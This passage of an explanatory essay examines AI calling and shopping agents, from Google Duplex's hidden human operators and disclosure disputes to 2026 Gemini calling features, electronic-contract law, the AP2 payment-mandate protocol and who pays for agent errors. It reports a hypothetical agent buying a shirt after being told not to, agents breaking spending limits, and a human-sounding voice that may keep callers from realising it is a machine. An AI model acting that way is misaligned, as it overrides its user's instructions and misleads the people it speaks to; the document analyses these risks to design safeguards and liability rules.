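| Calls that started with software | 15% of 75% = 11.25% | 75% − 11.25% = 63.75%, or about 64% |

The newspaper's wording supports 64%. Both figures fit Google's 2018 statement that Duplex completed most of its tasks without human involvement, but they also mean that people took part in more than a third of the calls.

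The newspaper's own tests suggested that people did even more of the calling, but the tests were too few to show that Google's figures were wrong. Its reporters tried more than a dozen times and got four bookings, three of them made entirely by people. If each booking had an independent 25% chance of going to a human caller, three or more out of four would happen only about 5% of the time. But two of the four were at the same Tibetan restaurant, and whatever made Google use a person there probably applied both times.

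Voicebot overstated when it wrote that Google had never indicated that people were involved, since Leviathan and Matias had mentioned the operators a year earlier. But they had described people finishing difficult calls, not placing a quarter of all calls from the start.

### What sent a request to a person

Google checked each request before deciding who should call. Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans (Updated)* (2019) lists several reasons for using a person:

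- The name on the reservation sounded like spam or a prank.
- The user's phone number was from outside the United States.
- The restaurant was in a hotel.

Google also had people make calls when it wasn't sure whether a restaurant took reservations. It said this may have been why a person called the Tibetan restaurant. That reservation succeeded, but when the reporters booked there again the next day, a person called again.

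In these cases a person made the call without the software trying first, so the 25% is not a failure rate. The 15% is closer to one, but it leaves out the requests that Google had already judged risky or uncertain. Duplex would probably have needed help more often if it had attempted those too.

The checks were sensible, and they protected the restaurant more than the user. A prankster can reserve a Saturday table under a made-up name without losing anything, but the restaurant that holds it loses that table's income for the evening.

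### The worker the user didn't know about

When a user asked "the assistant" to book a table, a worker in a call center might learn the user's name, when they would be out and how many people would be with them. That is harmless for most dinners, but it would matter more for a clinic appointment or for the flower order, where the worker would see the mother's address and the message on the card.

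Human help also made Duplex look more reliable than its software was. A user who got a table ten times out of ten could reasonably conclude that the software never failed, even if human operators had taken part in three or four of the calls. If the user then trusted the software with a task that had no operators behind it, they would be relying on a record that software and people had achieved together. A company should therefore report how many tasks its software finishes alone, separately from those that people finish or help with.

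Facebook was more open about a similar arrangement. When it began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app, with a small group of users in California in August 2015, it said that people trained and supervised the software. Workers completed what the software couldn't, so M could accept a far wider range of requests than Duplex, including buying gifts and arranging travel. But a service that needs so many workers is expensive to offer to everyone, and Facebook closed M in January 2018.

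Using human operators is reasonable if the user knows about them. The assistant should explain before the call that a person may take over, and let the user cancel. The operator, like the software, should see only the information the call requires.

### The argument over a human-sounding voice

In May 2018, Google played recordings at its developer conference of Duplex talking to a hair salon and a restaurant. BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that the voice said "um" and "hmm", and that the audience cheered. Neither employee appeared to know that the caller was a machine.

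The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called this "horrifying" and wrote that Silicon Valley was "ethically lost, rudderless and has not learned a thing". According to Fortune (2018), Google replied that it was designing Duplex with "disclosure built-in" and that the recordings came from an early demonstration. Leviathan and Matias had already written that businesses should understand the purpose of a call, but Google had not decided how to tell them.

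By the press tests in June 2018, Google's phone-calling service was disclosing that it was automated. Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service* describes a caller that introduced itself as an automated service from Google and said it would record the call. When the reporter asked whether it was human or a computer, it repeated that it was automated.

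Google kept the hesitations, which covered awkward joins between pieces of recorded speech and gave the software time to work out a reply. Google also found in user studies that conversations sounded more natural with them. When the company tried a plainly digital voice, Huffman said, many people hung up and more bookings went unfinished.

Those hang-ups can support either side. An employee who assumes every robotic voice is a telemarketer may lose a real customer, so a friendlier voice helps both the employee and the customer. But some of those who hung up probably didn't want to talk to a machine. If a more human voice keeps them on the line because they don't realize it's a machine, Google gets more bookings by making it harder for them to refuse.

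Scientific American thought the spoken introduction had ended any concern about deceiving the receptionist, but this assumed that the receptionist heard it.

### What restaurant staff heard

A reporter for The Verge asked several restaurant workers about Duplex in May 2019. Myriah, a bartender at Sweet Afton, a busy pub in New York, had agreed to try it but ignored three calls because the caller ID showed "Google", which she took for spam. She answered the fourth without speaking and hung up "a little freaked out", according to *One year later, restaurants are still confused by Google Duplex*. She couldn't remember whether the caller had said it was a robot or mentioned recording.

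A few minutes later, another call came to confirm the name on the booking, this time in an Irish voice. Myriah had no way to know whether it was one of Duplex's several synthetic voices or a person in a call center.

Bee Thanaraksalakul, a waitress at a Thai restaurant in Queens, took a call from an artificial voice during the lunch rush. She missed the caller ID, didn't remember any warning about recording, and would never have guessed that the caller wasn't human. She found it easier to talk to than some customers. English is her second language, and people on the phone aren't always patient when she asks them to repeat something.

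There are only a few interviews, and the restaurant in Queens belonged to the reporter's parents, so they can't show how often staff missed the introduction. But an employee who is carrying plates when the call starts can easily miss a sentence spoken only once. If the employee later seems confused or asks who is calling, the caller should repeat the introduction.

Duplex could also say when it lacked information. In the one fully automated booking The New York Times got, the restaurant's manager, Jin Park, asked whether there would be any children. Duplex answered that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. Park was impressed, but he still didn't know whether to set out a high chair. He had also asked for the date and the party size several times, so the call probably took longer than one from the customer would have.

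Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reported during the pandemic that Duplex had completed more than a million bookings. Google did not publish how many were wrong or how many diners failed to appear. If 1% of the bookings failed in one of these ways, restaurants held about 10,000 tables for nobody. A restaurant that never signed up for the service had little chance to prevent a wrong booking.

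### How businesses could refuse

Google turned the calls on by default for businesses with a profile on its service. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) reported that some consultants who manage these profiles were unhappy about it. One of them said she had switched the calls off for about 200 locations and found them all switched on again the following week, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Turns On Assistant Calls For Local Businesses After Opting Out* (2019). This was a single report, and the cause may have been a software fault.

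There is a case for calling by default, because many small restaurants would never find the setting to allow calls, and most of them want bookings. A human assistant doesn't need permission to phone a restaurant. But software can make thousands of calls at once at almost no cost to the company that runs it, and each call takes up an employee's time.

Businesses can now refuse these calls more easily. Under Google's current rules, an employee can say "Please stop calling my business" during a call, or the owner can change a setting. Google also limits repeated calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night. A business that opts out may still get occasional calls from people at Google confirming its details.

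### Google's calls in 2026

In July 2025, Google began offering to phone local businesses for people who searched for services such as dog grooming. The user fills in a form, and Google calls several businesses to ask about prices and availability, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Can Now Call Local Businesses Using AI*. This is convenient for the user, but if Google calls six groomers about one dog, at least five of them spend time on the call without getting the booking.

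Google monitors and records the calls it makes from Search and Maps. As of July 2026, it made them only for customers in the United States, excluding Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. It didn't explain why it excluded these states, although state rules on automated calls are a plausible reason.

Call for Me followed on September 24, 2026, for some paying subscribers with Google's Pixel 11 phone. Gemini makes the call and waits on hold while the user follows a live transcript and can take over at any point (Oberoi, 2026, *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*). The user has to step in to make a payment or share health information (Chen, 2026, *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*).

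The transcript solves much of the problem with Duplex's operators, because when the conversation gets difficult, the user can take over, and the user knows details such as whether there will be children at dinner. But the user has to be following the transcript, which removes some of the benefit of having software make the call.

In November, Google added calls to Tasks in Gemini, its assistant's mode for longer errands. Tasks became free in six countries on November 17, and some of the new features launched first in the United States (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Woodward, a Google vice president, had asked Gemini to book a service for his family's car. It phoned the two nearest dealerships at once, waited on hold and made an appointment in under five minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026).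 Gemini told the dealerships right away that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out at any time.

Calling both dealerships at once saved time for Woodward but not for the dealership that didn't get the booking. It could also lead to a double booking. If both offer a slot at the same moment and the software accepts both, one mechanic will wait for a car that never arrives. Calling the dealerships in turn would avoid this. When the software calls them at once, it should let only one call accept an offer and end the other politely.

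### What the law requires

Google promised disclosure in 2018 because of public criticism. Legislators have since written rules, but they don't cover every call.

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law allows bots that clearly disclose they are bots. It was written for automated accounts on websites and apps, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary phone call to a restaurant. Even if it did, an assistant booking a table its user wants might not be deceiving anyone about the content of the call.

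Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is much closer to the Duplex case. A company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty applies even if the company does not intend to deceive anyone. It is hard to argue that a voice saying "um" on the phone is obviously an AI, so a provider could not lawfully make calls like those in the 2018 demonstration without disclosing that the caller is an AI.

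The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for this duty. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but the extra time it suggested under Article 50 was for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. None of the six countries where Tasks is free is in the European Union, but a company that plans to offer such calls in the EU should build in the disclosure from the start.

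Article 50 wouldn't have helped the waiter at Lao Thai Kitchen, because his caller was human. It also doesn't require a company to tell users that a human worker might finish their call, though European data protection law may require that.

### When the caller can discuss anything

Several of Duplex's old limits no longer apply. *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google used to train a separate dialogue model for each kind of call, but the whole system now runs on its Gemini 4 models and accepts requests in the user's own words. A modern language model should be able to handle a question about a high chair, and it can prompt the user for an answer it lacks.

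But the narrow list of tasks had also limited what Duplex could agree to. A caller that can discuss anything can also accept a cancellation fee, a table outside in November or a more expensive bouquet. In Tasks, a brief that the user approves before the call sets these limits. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), Gemini may accept a table at 7:30 instead of 7:00 if the brief allows it, but the user has to handle any deposit the restaurant wants because Gemini can't pay by phone.

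Payments are easy to block, since the software can't read out a card number it doesn't have, but spoken promises are harder to control. On a website, an ordinary program can reject an order for $64 before it goes out. On the phone, the software may place the order just by saying "yes", and the florist may start cutting the stems as soon as she hears it.

The original Duplex wrote each reply as text before speaking it, and a system built that way can check the text first. Checking every reply might take too long, because people expect an almost instant answer to "hello?", and Duplex sometimes responded in less than a tenth of a second. But only a few sentences in a call commit the user to anything. Before one of those, the software can say, "One moment, I need to check with my customer," as a human assistant would. It can then compare the offer with the user's instructions, or ask the user.

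If the brief for the flower order keeps the $60 limit and the florist has only a $64 bouquet, the agent should ask her to hold it for ten minutes while it checks the price with the user. It should call her back even if the user says no, so that she can sell the bouquet to somebody else.

Unreleased code suggests that Google's Call for Me could eventually phone users' friends and relatives, as well as businesses, to pass on information or ask questions (Schenck, 2026, *Forget booking restaurant reservations*). A user's mother has no business profile where she can turn off these calls, and she may worry that an artificial voice claiming to call for her son is a scam, especially if it asks whether she'll be home on a certain day. The agent should text her for permission before its first call, and never call if she declines.

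## Recording actions, undoing them and deciding who pays

An agent will sometimes do something its user didn't want, however carefully its designer limits it. Someone then has to find out what happened, reverse it if that is still possible, and pay for any remaining loss. With the older assistants, one company could often do all of this.

When a customer bought something from Amazon through Alexa, Amazon ran both the assistant and the shop, and charged the card. It also kept a recording of the request, which the customer could play back in the Alexa app. The family in the dollhouse story had a log of what the girl said and could return the dollhouse for free, without anyone having to prove whose fault the order was. Amazon would have paid some postage for a return, but that probably would have cost it less than disputing the order with a regular customer.

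This didn't work when Alexa passed the request to another company. If Alexa misheard a request for a Lyft ride, Amazon had the record of what was said, but Lyft provided the ride and decided whether to refund the fare. There were also mistakes that no company could repair. Amazon could explain how Alexa had sent the Portland couple's conversation to the husband's employee, but it couldn't make him forget what he had heard. If Viv had sent $20 to the wrong Adam, getting it back would have depended on that Adam being honest enough to return it.

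A designer can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. An agent could hold an email for a minute, or an order until the evening, and tell the user how to cancel it. Delay doesn't work for concert tickets that sell out in seconds, and a florist can accept a cancellation only until she has prepared the flowers.

Agents usually buy from companies other than their maker, so even a simple purchase now resembles the Lyft ride more than the dollhouse. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, for example, leave delivery and returns to the merchant, according to Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

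### The law on software that makes contracts

Before any of these assistants existed, American law had largely ruled out the argument that an order creates no contract if no person agreed to it. A user might try this argument when a florist refuses a refund. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law that its drafters recommended to every state. Forty-nine states have enacted it, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025). New York has its own statute, which Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* describes.

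UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. An ordinary online checkout qualifies, and an agent built on a language model very probably does too. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between the parties they act for, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*). A program and a person can also form one if the person has reason to know that their action will complete the deal. Other law determines the contract's terms, as Ohio's version states (Trellis, *Section 130613 automated transaction contracts terms*).

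Section 14 provides only that a contract "may" result. The user can't escape the order just because no human looked at it, but can still argue that the agent had no authority to place it. Courts have long dealt with this argument in cases about human agents. An employer can be bound by an employee who ignored instructions, if the employer gave the other side good reason to think the employee had authority. A retailer could make the same argument about a customer who connected an agent to a shopping account. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning extends to software.

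Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes made in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. Under the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, the individual must promptly report the error, explain that they didn't intend to be bound, and take reasonable steps to return what they received. They also must not have benefited from it.

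Suppose a customer on a florist's website types 11 bouquets instead of 1, and the site takes the order without showing a summary. The customer can cancel if they act quickly. A summary page before the final click protects both the florist and the customer.

It is much less clear whether section 10 helps when the customer's own agent makes the mistake. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that people could avoid an agent's transactions if they had no opportunity to correct an error, which seems optimistic. If the agent orders 11 bouquets after its user asked for one, the user hasn't made an error, and the agent was working for the user. The florist's site may also have shown a summary, which the agent clicked past. The user could argue that the agent belongs to the company that provides it, but that is a better argument against the provider than against the florist.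 Stanford Law School draws the safer conclusion that providers should build in ways to prevent and correct errors to reduce their own liability.

### The shirt that nobody was supposed to buy

Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the law is only part of the difficulty. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and buys it anyway. The user disputes the charge, and three companies check their records.

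| Company | What it can prove | What its records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The order came through the user's account | The instruction not to buy |
| Agent provider | The user said not to buy | Proof that this charge came from that task |
| Payment service | The card paid for the shirt | What the user asked for |

All three sets of records can be accurate without settling the dispute. The companies may use different labels for the same customer, and the retailer may recognize the provider without knowing which agent placed the order.

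The retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier when connecting the agent to the shop. The token gave the agent permission to use the account, including the checkout. The retailer couldn't tell from it whether the user wanted to buy anything that day, because the instruction not to buy never left the provider's system.

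The company whose agent made the mistake therefore holds the user's best evidence. It might hand the evidence over willingly, but a user shouldn't have to rely on that. Kiplinger advises users to take screenshots of the transactions, dispute the charge in writing and revoke the agent's access.

### How a payment mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Others can check it, and the check fails if anyone has changed the record.

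According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the current specification, each purchase needs two mandates. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent is buying. The Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment and covers the amount, the payee and the card. If the user is present, the flower order would go like this:

1. The florist puts together the order and signs it, committing to the bouquet and the price.
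2. The agent drafts both mandates and links them to that order with a hash, a short digital fingerprint of its contents.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the user the details and asks for approval, for example with a fingerprint scan.
4. The trusted surface signs the mandates, and the agent passes them on.
5. The florist and the payment companies check the mandates before completing the order, then return signed receipts.

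If the user won't be present for the purchase, they sign "open" mandates that contain limits. The agent later fills in a specific purchase and signs it with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase fits the limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the available limits, including merchants, products, amount, payment method, dates and a total budget for repeated purchases. If a company's software doesn't recognize a limit, it has to reject the purchase, which is the right default.

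AP2's designers assumed that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to perform the checks.

The standard limits don't fully cover the flower order. An open Checkout Mandate can restrict the merchant and the products, but AP2 has no standard limit for the delivery address or date, so a $58 bouquet addressed to a former colleague could pass every standard check. Developers can define further limits, and anyone building a gift service should start with the address. The product limit uses a list of item numbers, so someone has to choose which bouquets count as "flowers" before the user signs. If a merchant can't tell whether an order fits the limits, it can ask for the user to come back and approve it directly.

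The documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, so a $60 limit should be entered as 6000, but one of its examples has 100.50. A developer who followed that example and entered 60.00 would have set a limit of 60 cents. That mistake would only stop the order, but a payment company that misread 6000 as dollars would allow a bouquet costing up to $6,000.

In one of the two arrangements AP2 supports, the agent's provider confirms the user's consent and signs for the user with the provider's own key. That signature may satisfy a florist who trusts the provider, but it is weaker evidence when the user and the provider disagree about what the user approved.

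AP2 would have stopped the shirt purchase if everyone involved had used it. The user never agreed to buy the shirt, so there would have been no mandate, and a merchant following AP2 must refuse an agent's order without one. But mandates protect the user only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that can also reach the retailer's ordinary checkout, with a saved card, could buy the shirt there.

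### Which disputes a mandate can settle

An earlier version of the specification, AP2 0.1, suggests what evidence would help in several kinds of dispute. Its designers describe this as guidance, because each payment network writes its own rules on liability. The first five rows below follow their list, and the last adds a case they left out.

| Dispute | Useful evidence | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
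| The user approved the order, then claims it was fraud | The signed mandate | Usually, that the user agreed |
| The agent chose the wrong shoes and the user approved them | The signed order, showing those shoes | That the user had a chance to notice |
| The agent broke a signed limit | The limit and the final order | That the agent was wrong, but not who pays |
| The merchant never delivered | The order, the payment and any proof of shipping | Usually, that the merchant owes a refund |
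| A thief used the account | Records of how the user signed in | Perhaps nothing, if the thief passed the checks |
| The agent kept to every limit but chose badly | The limits and the final order, which match | Only that the agent kept to the limits |

The last kind may become the most common as agents get better at following explicit limits. In Wagman's example, an agent plans a family vacation with a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an airline offer that removes the checked bags. All the payments were authorized, and the companies delivered what the agent ordered.

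Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives a subtler case. An agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the passenger's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could argue that enough time to make the connection was an unspoken condition. Most people would agree, though nobody signed anything that said so. No user can list every such condition, so better mandates will reduce these disputes but not end them.

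AP2 also leaves others to decide how disputes proceed, how long each company keeps its records and how anyone retrieves them. Even a perfect mandate is no use in a dispute if the florist has deleted it. Massar adds in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that AP2 gives the user no way to start a return without an agent. A customer can still phone the florist, but if her staff can find an order only by its mandate, a customer who has cancelled the agent may have trouble proving which flowers they bought.

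### Senator Warner's bill

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051; U.S. Senate, 2026) on July 21, 2026. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was still pending when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyzed it later that month. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

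The bill would require large online platforms to let people use agents of their choice, and agent providers would have to register with the FTC. Warner's discussion draft from June, also published by the U.S. Senate, sets out the agents' duties. An agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It would have to record its actions as it takes them and show the user those records on request. It couldn't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. Terms of service couldn't waive any of these duties.

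The prudence duty would fit Goodwin's flight, because a prudent person wouldn't book that connection. The records would only partly help with the shirt, because the bill doesn't expressly require the provider's records to connect with those of the retailer and the payment service. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't decide when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization.

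The draft's reach is also limited. It covers agents that users authorize to deal with large platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million American customers in a month. It is unclear whether the duties would apply to an order from a neighborhood florist's own website.

The bill would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards for proving what a user authorized and for auditing an agent's actions. NIST has separately been consulting on agents' identities and permissions since February 2026. But its first effort covers agents working inside organizations and leaves consumer agents that deal with outside companies for later, according to Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026), which reprints Luitel's article.

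### What banks and card companies offer now

For now, users will probably have to pay for an agent's mistakes unless the merchant accepts a return. Aaron Painter, who runs an identity verification company, told Kiplinger that banks consider the user who authorized an agent responsible for its purchases. They treat the agent much like a friend who borrowed the customer's card.

That comparison has some basis in American law. Under the federal rules for debit cards, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card to the person who made it. The rules for credit cards also let customers dispute goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. That rule might help a customer if the florist sent dead tulips, but not if she sent exactly what the agent ordered. Speakers at a banking conference in November 2026 also said that credit and debit cards give shoppers different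 grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

Kiplinger reported the same month that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. How much this protects a customer depends on the terms, especially whether "incorrect" covers a poor choice as well as one that went against the customer's instructions. In June, Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a financial data company, told a panel that liability was still among the big unsolved problems holding back shopping agents, according to Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026).

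### Who should bear the loss

Wagman suggests deciding in advance who pays for harm, for example by asking who could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chip cards, making whichever party hadn't adopted the chip pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. This gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

Under this test, the provider has the weakest excuse when an agent breaks a clear instruction. It built the agent, sees mistakes across all its customers and can add a check that stops the next one. It can also spread the cost. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 broke a limit and lost $60. Covering the losses would cost the provider six cents per purchase, whereas the affected user would otherwise lose $60. At the November conference, an enforcement attorney from New York also argued that providers should pay when their software exceeds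 its instructions.

Providers can reply that some users will approve a purchase, regret it and blame the agent. Signed mandates would show that many of these claims are false. Providers would also raise their prices or refuse risky errands, which may be reasonable for nonrefundable flights. Software that people run themselves is a harder problem. Warner's draft counts a user who operates their own agent as its provider, so if the provider must cover the loss, that user would pay.

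The merchant should pay if it accepts an order without making the checks it agreed to, or if it describes its goods misleadingly to an agent. It also decides whether customers can cancel. But a florist who checked the limits and delivered the bouquet that was ordered has done her job, and she can't resell week-old tulips. If she had to refund every customer who disliked their agent's choice, she would have good reason to stop taking orders from agents.

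There is a good case for making the user pay when they saw and approved the final order, or when the agent made a reasonable choice within the limits. The user chose the agent and benefits from the time it saves. Someone who asks for "nice flowers" and gets carnations can be more specific next time. Charging the user for the shirt is much harder to justify, because "do not buy it" was already a specific instruction.

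Choices like the one-hour connection fall in between. The best rule is probably that the provider pays if no sensible person would have made the choice, and the user pays otherwise. People will disagree about what is sensible, but courts regularly settle such disputes about human professionals. AI labs, payment companies and shopping platforms are writing the current protocols, and Wagman expects them to handle liability badly because each wants someone else to take the loss. Legislators or regulators will probably have to have the final say on who pays.

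### A record of the flower order

Each of these rules depends on being able to show what the user asked for and what the agent did. Luitel's article proposes giving each task a random reference number that all the companies involved keep with their records. The number lets an investigator match the florist's order to the user's request, but it grants no authority. The table applies the idea to the $58 tulips, with a few additions.

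| Entry | Contents | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Send my mother flowers for her birthday, for no more than $60" | Provider |
| Approved limits | One bouquet, to the mother at 14 Elm Street, by her birthday, $60 including delivery and tax | Provider, with the relevant parts going to the florist and the payment company |
| Authority | The account that approved the task, the agent that received it, the time and the expiry date | Provider |
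| Task reference | A random number used only for this order | All three companies |
| Offer | Tulips, $58 in total, arriving Tuesday, free cancellation until noon on Monday | Florist |
| Approval | The details shown to the user, and the user's signature | Provider and florist |
| Checks | Price and address compared with the limits, with the time and result | Florist and payment company |
| Outcome | Payment, delivery, and any cancellation or refund | All three companies |

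The provider should sign the limits before the agent starts shopping, so nobody can rewrite them to match the purchase. Each company should also store its entries in a form that reveals later changes, and keep them at least until the user can no longer dispute the charge. The florist doesn't need to see the user's original words, which might include a remark about last year's bouquet.

The record should consist of what the agent read, sent and received. An agent can also explain fluently why it bought something, but an explanation written afterwards is poor evidence of what led to the purchase.

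The record should also include failed attempts. If the agent first tried to buy the $64 bouquet and the payment company refused, the user lost nothing, but should still get a short message: "Your agent tried to spend $64. Your limit is $60, so the payment did not go through." The user can then raise the limit, or decide not to trust that agent with more expensive purchases.
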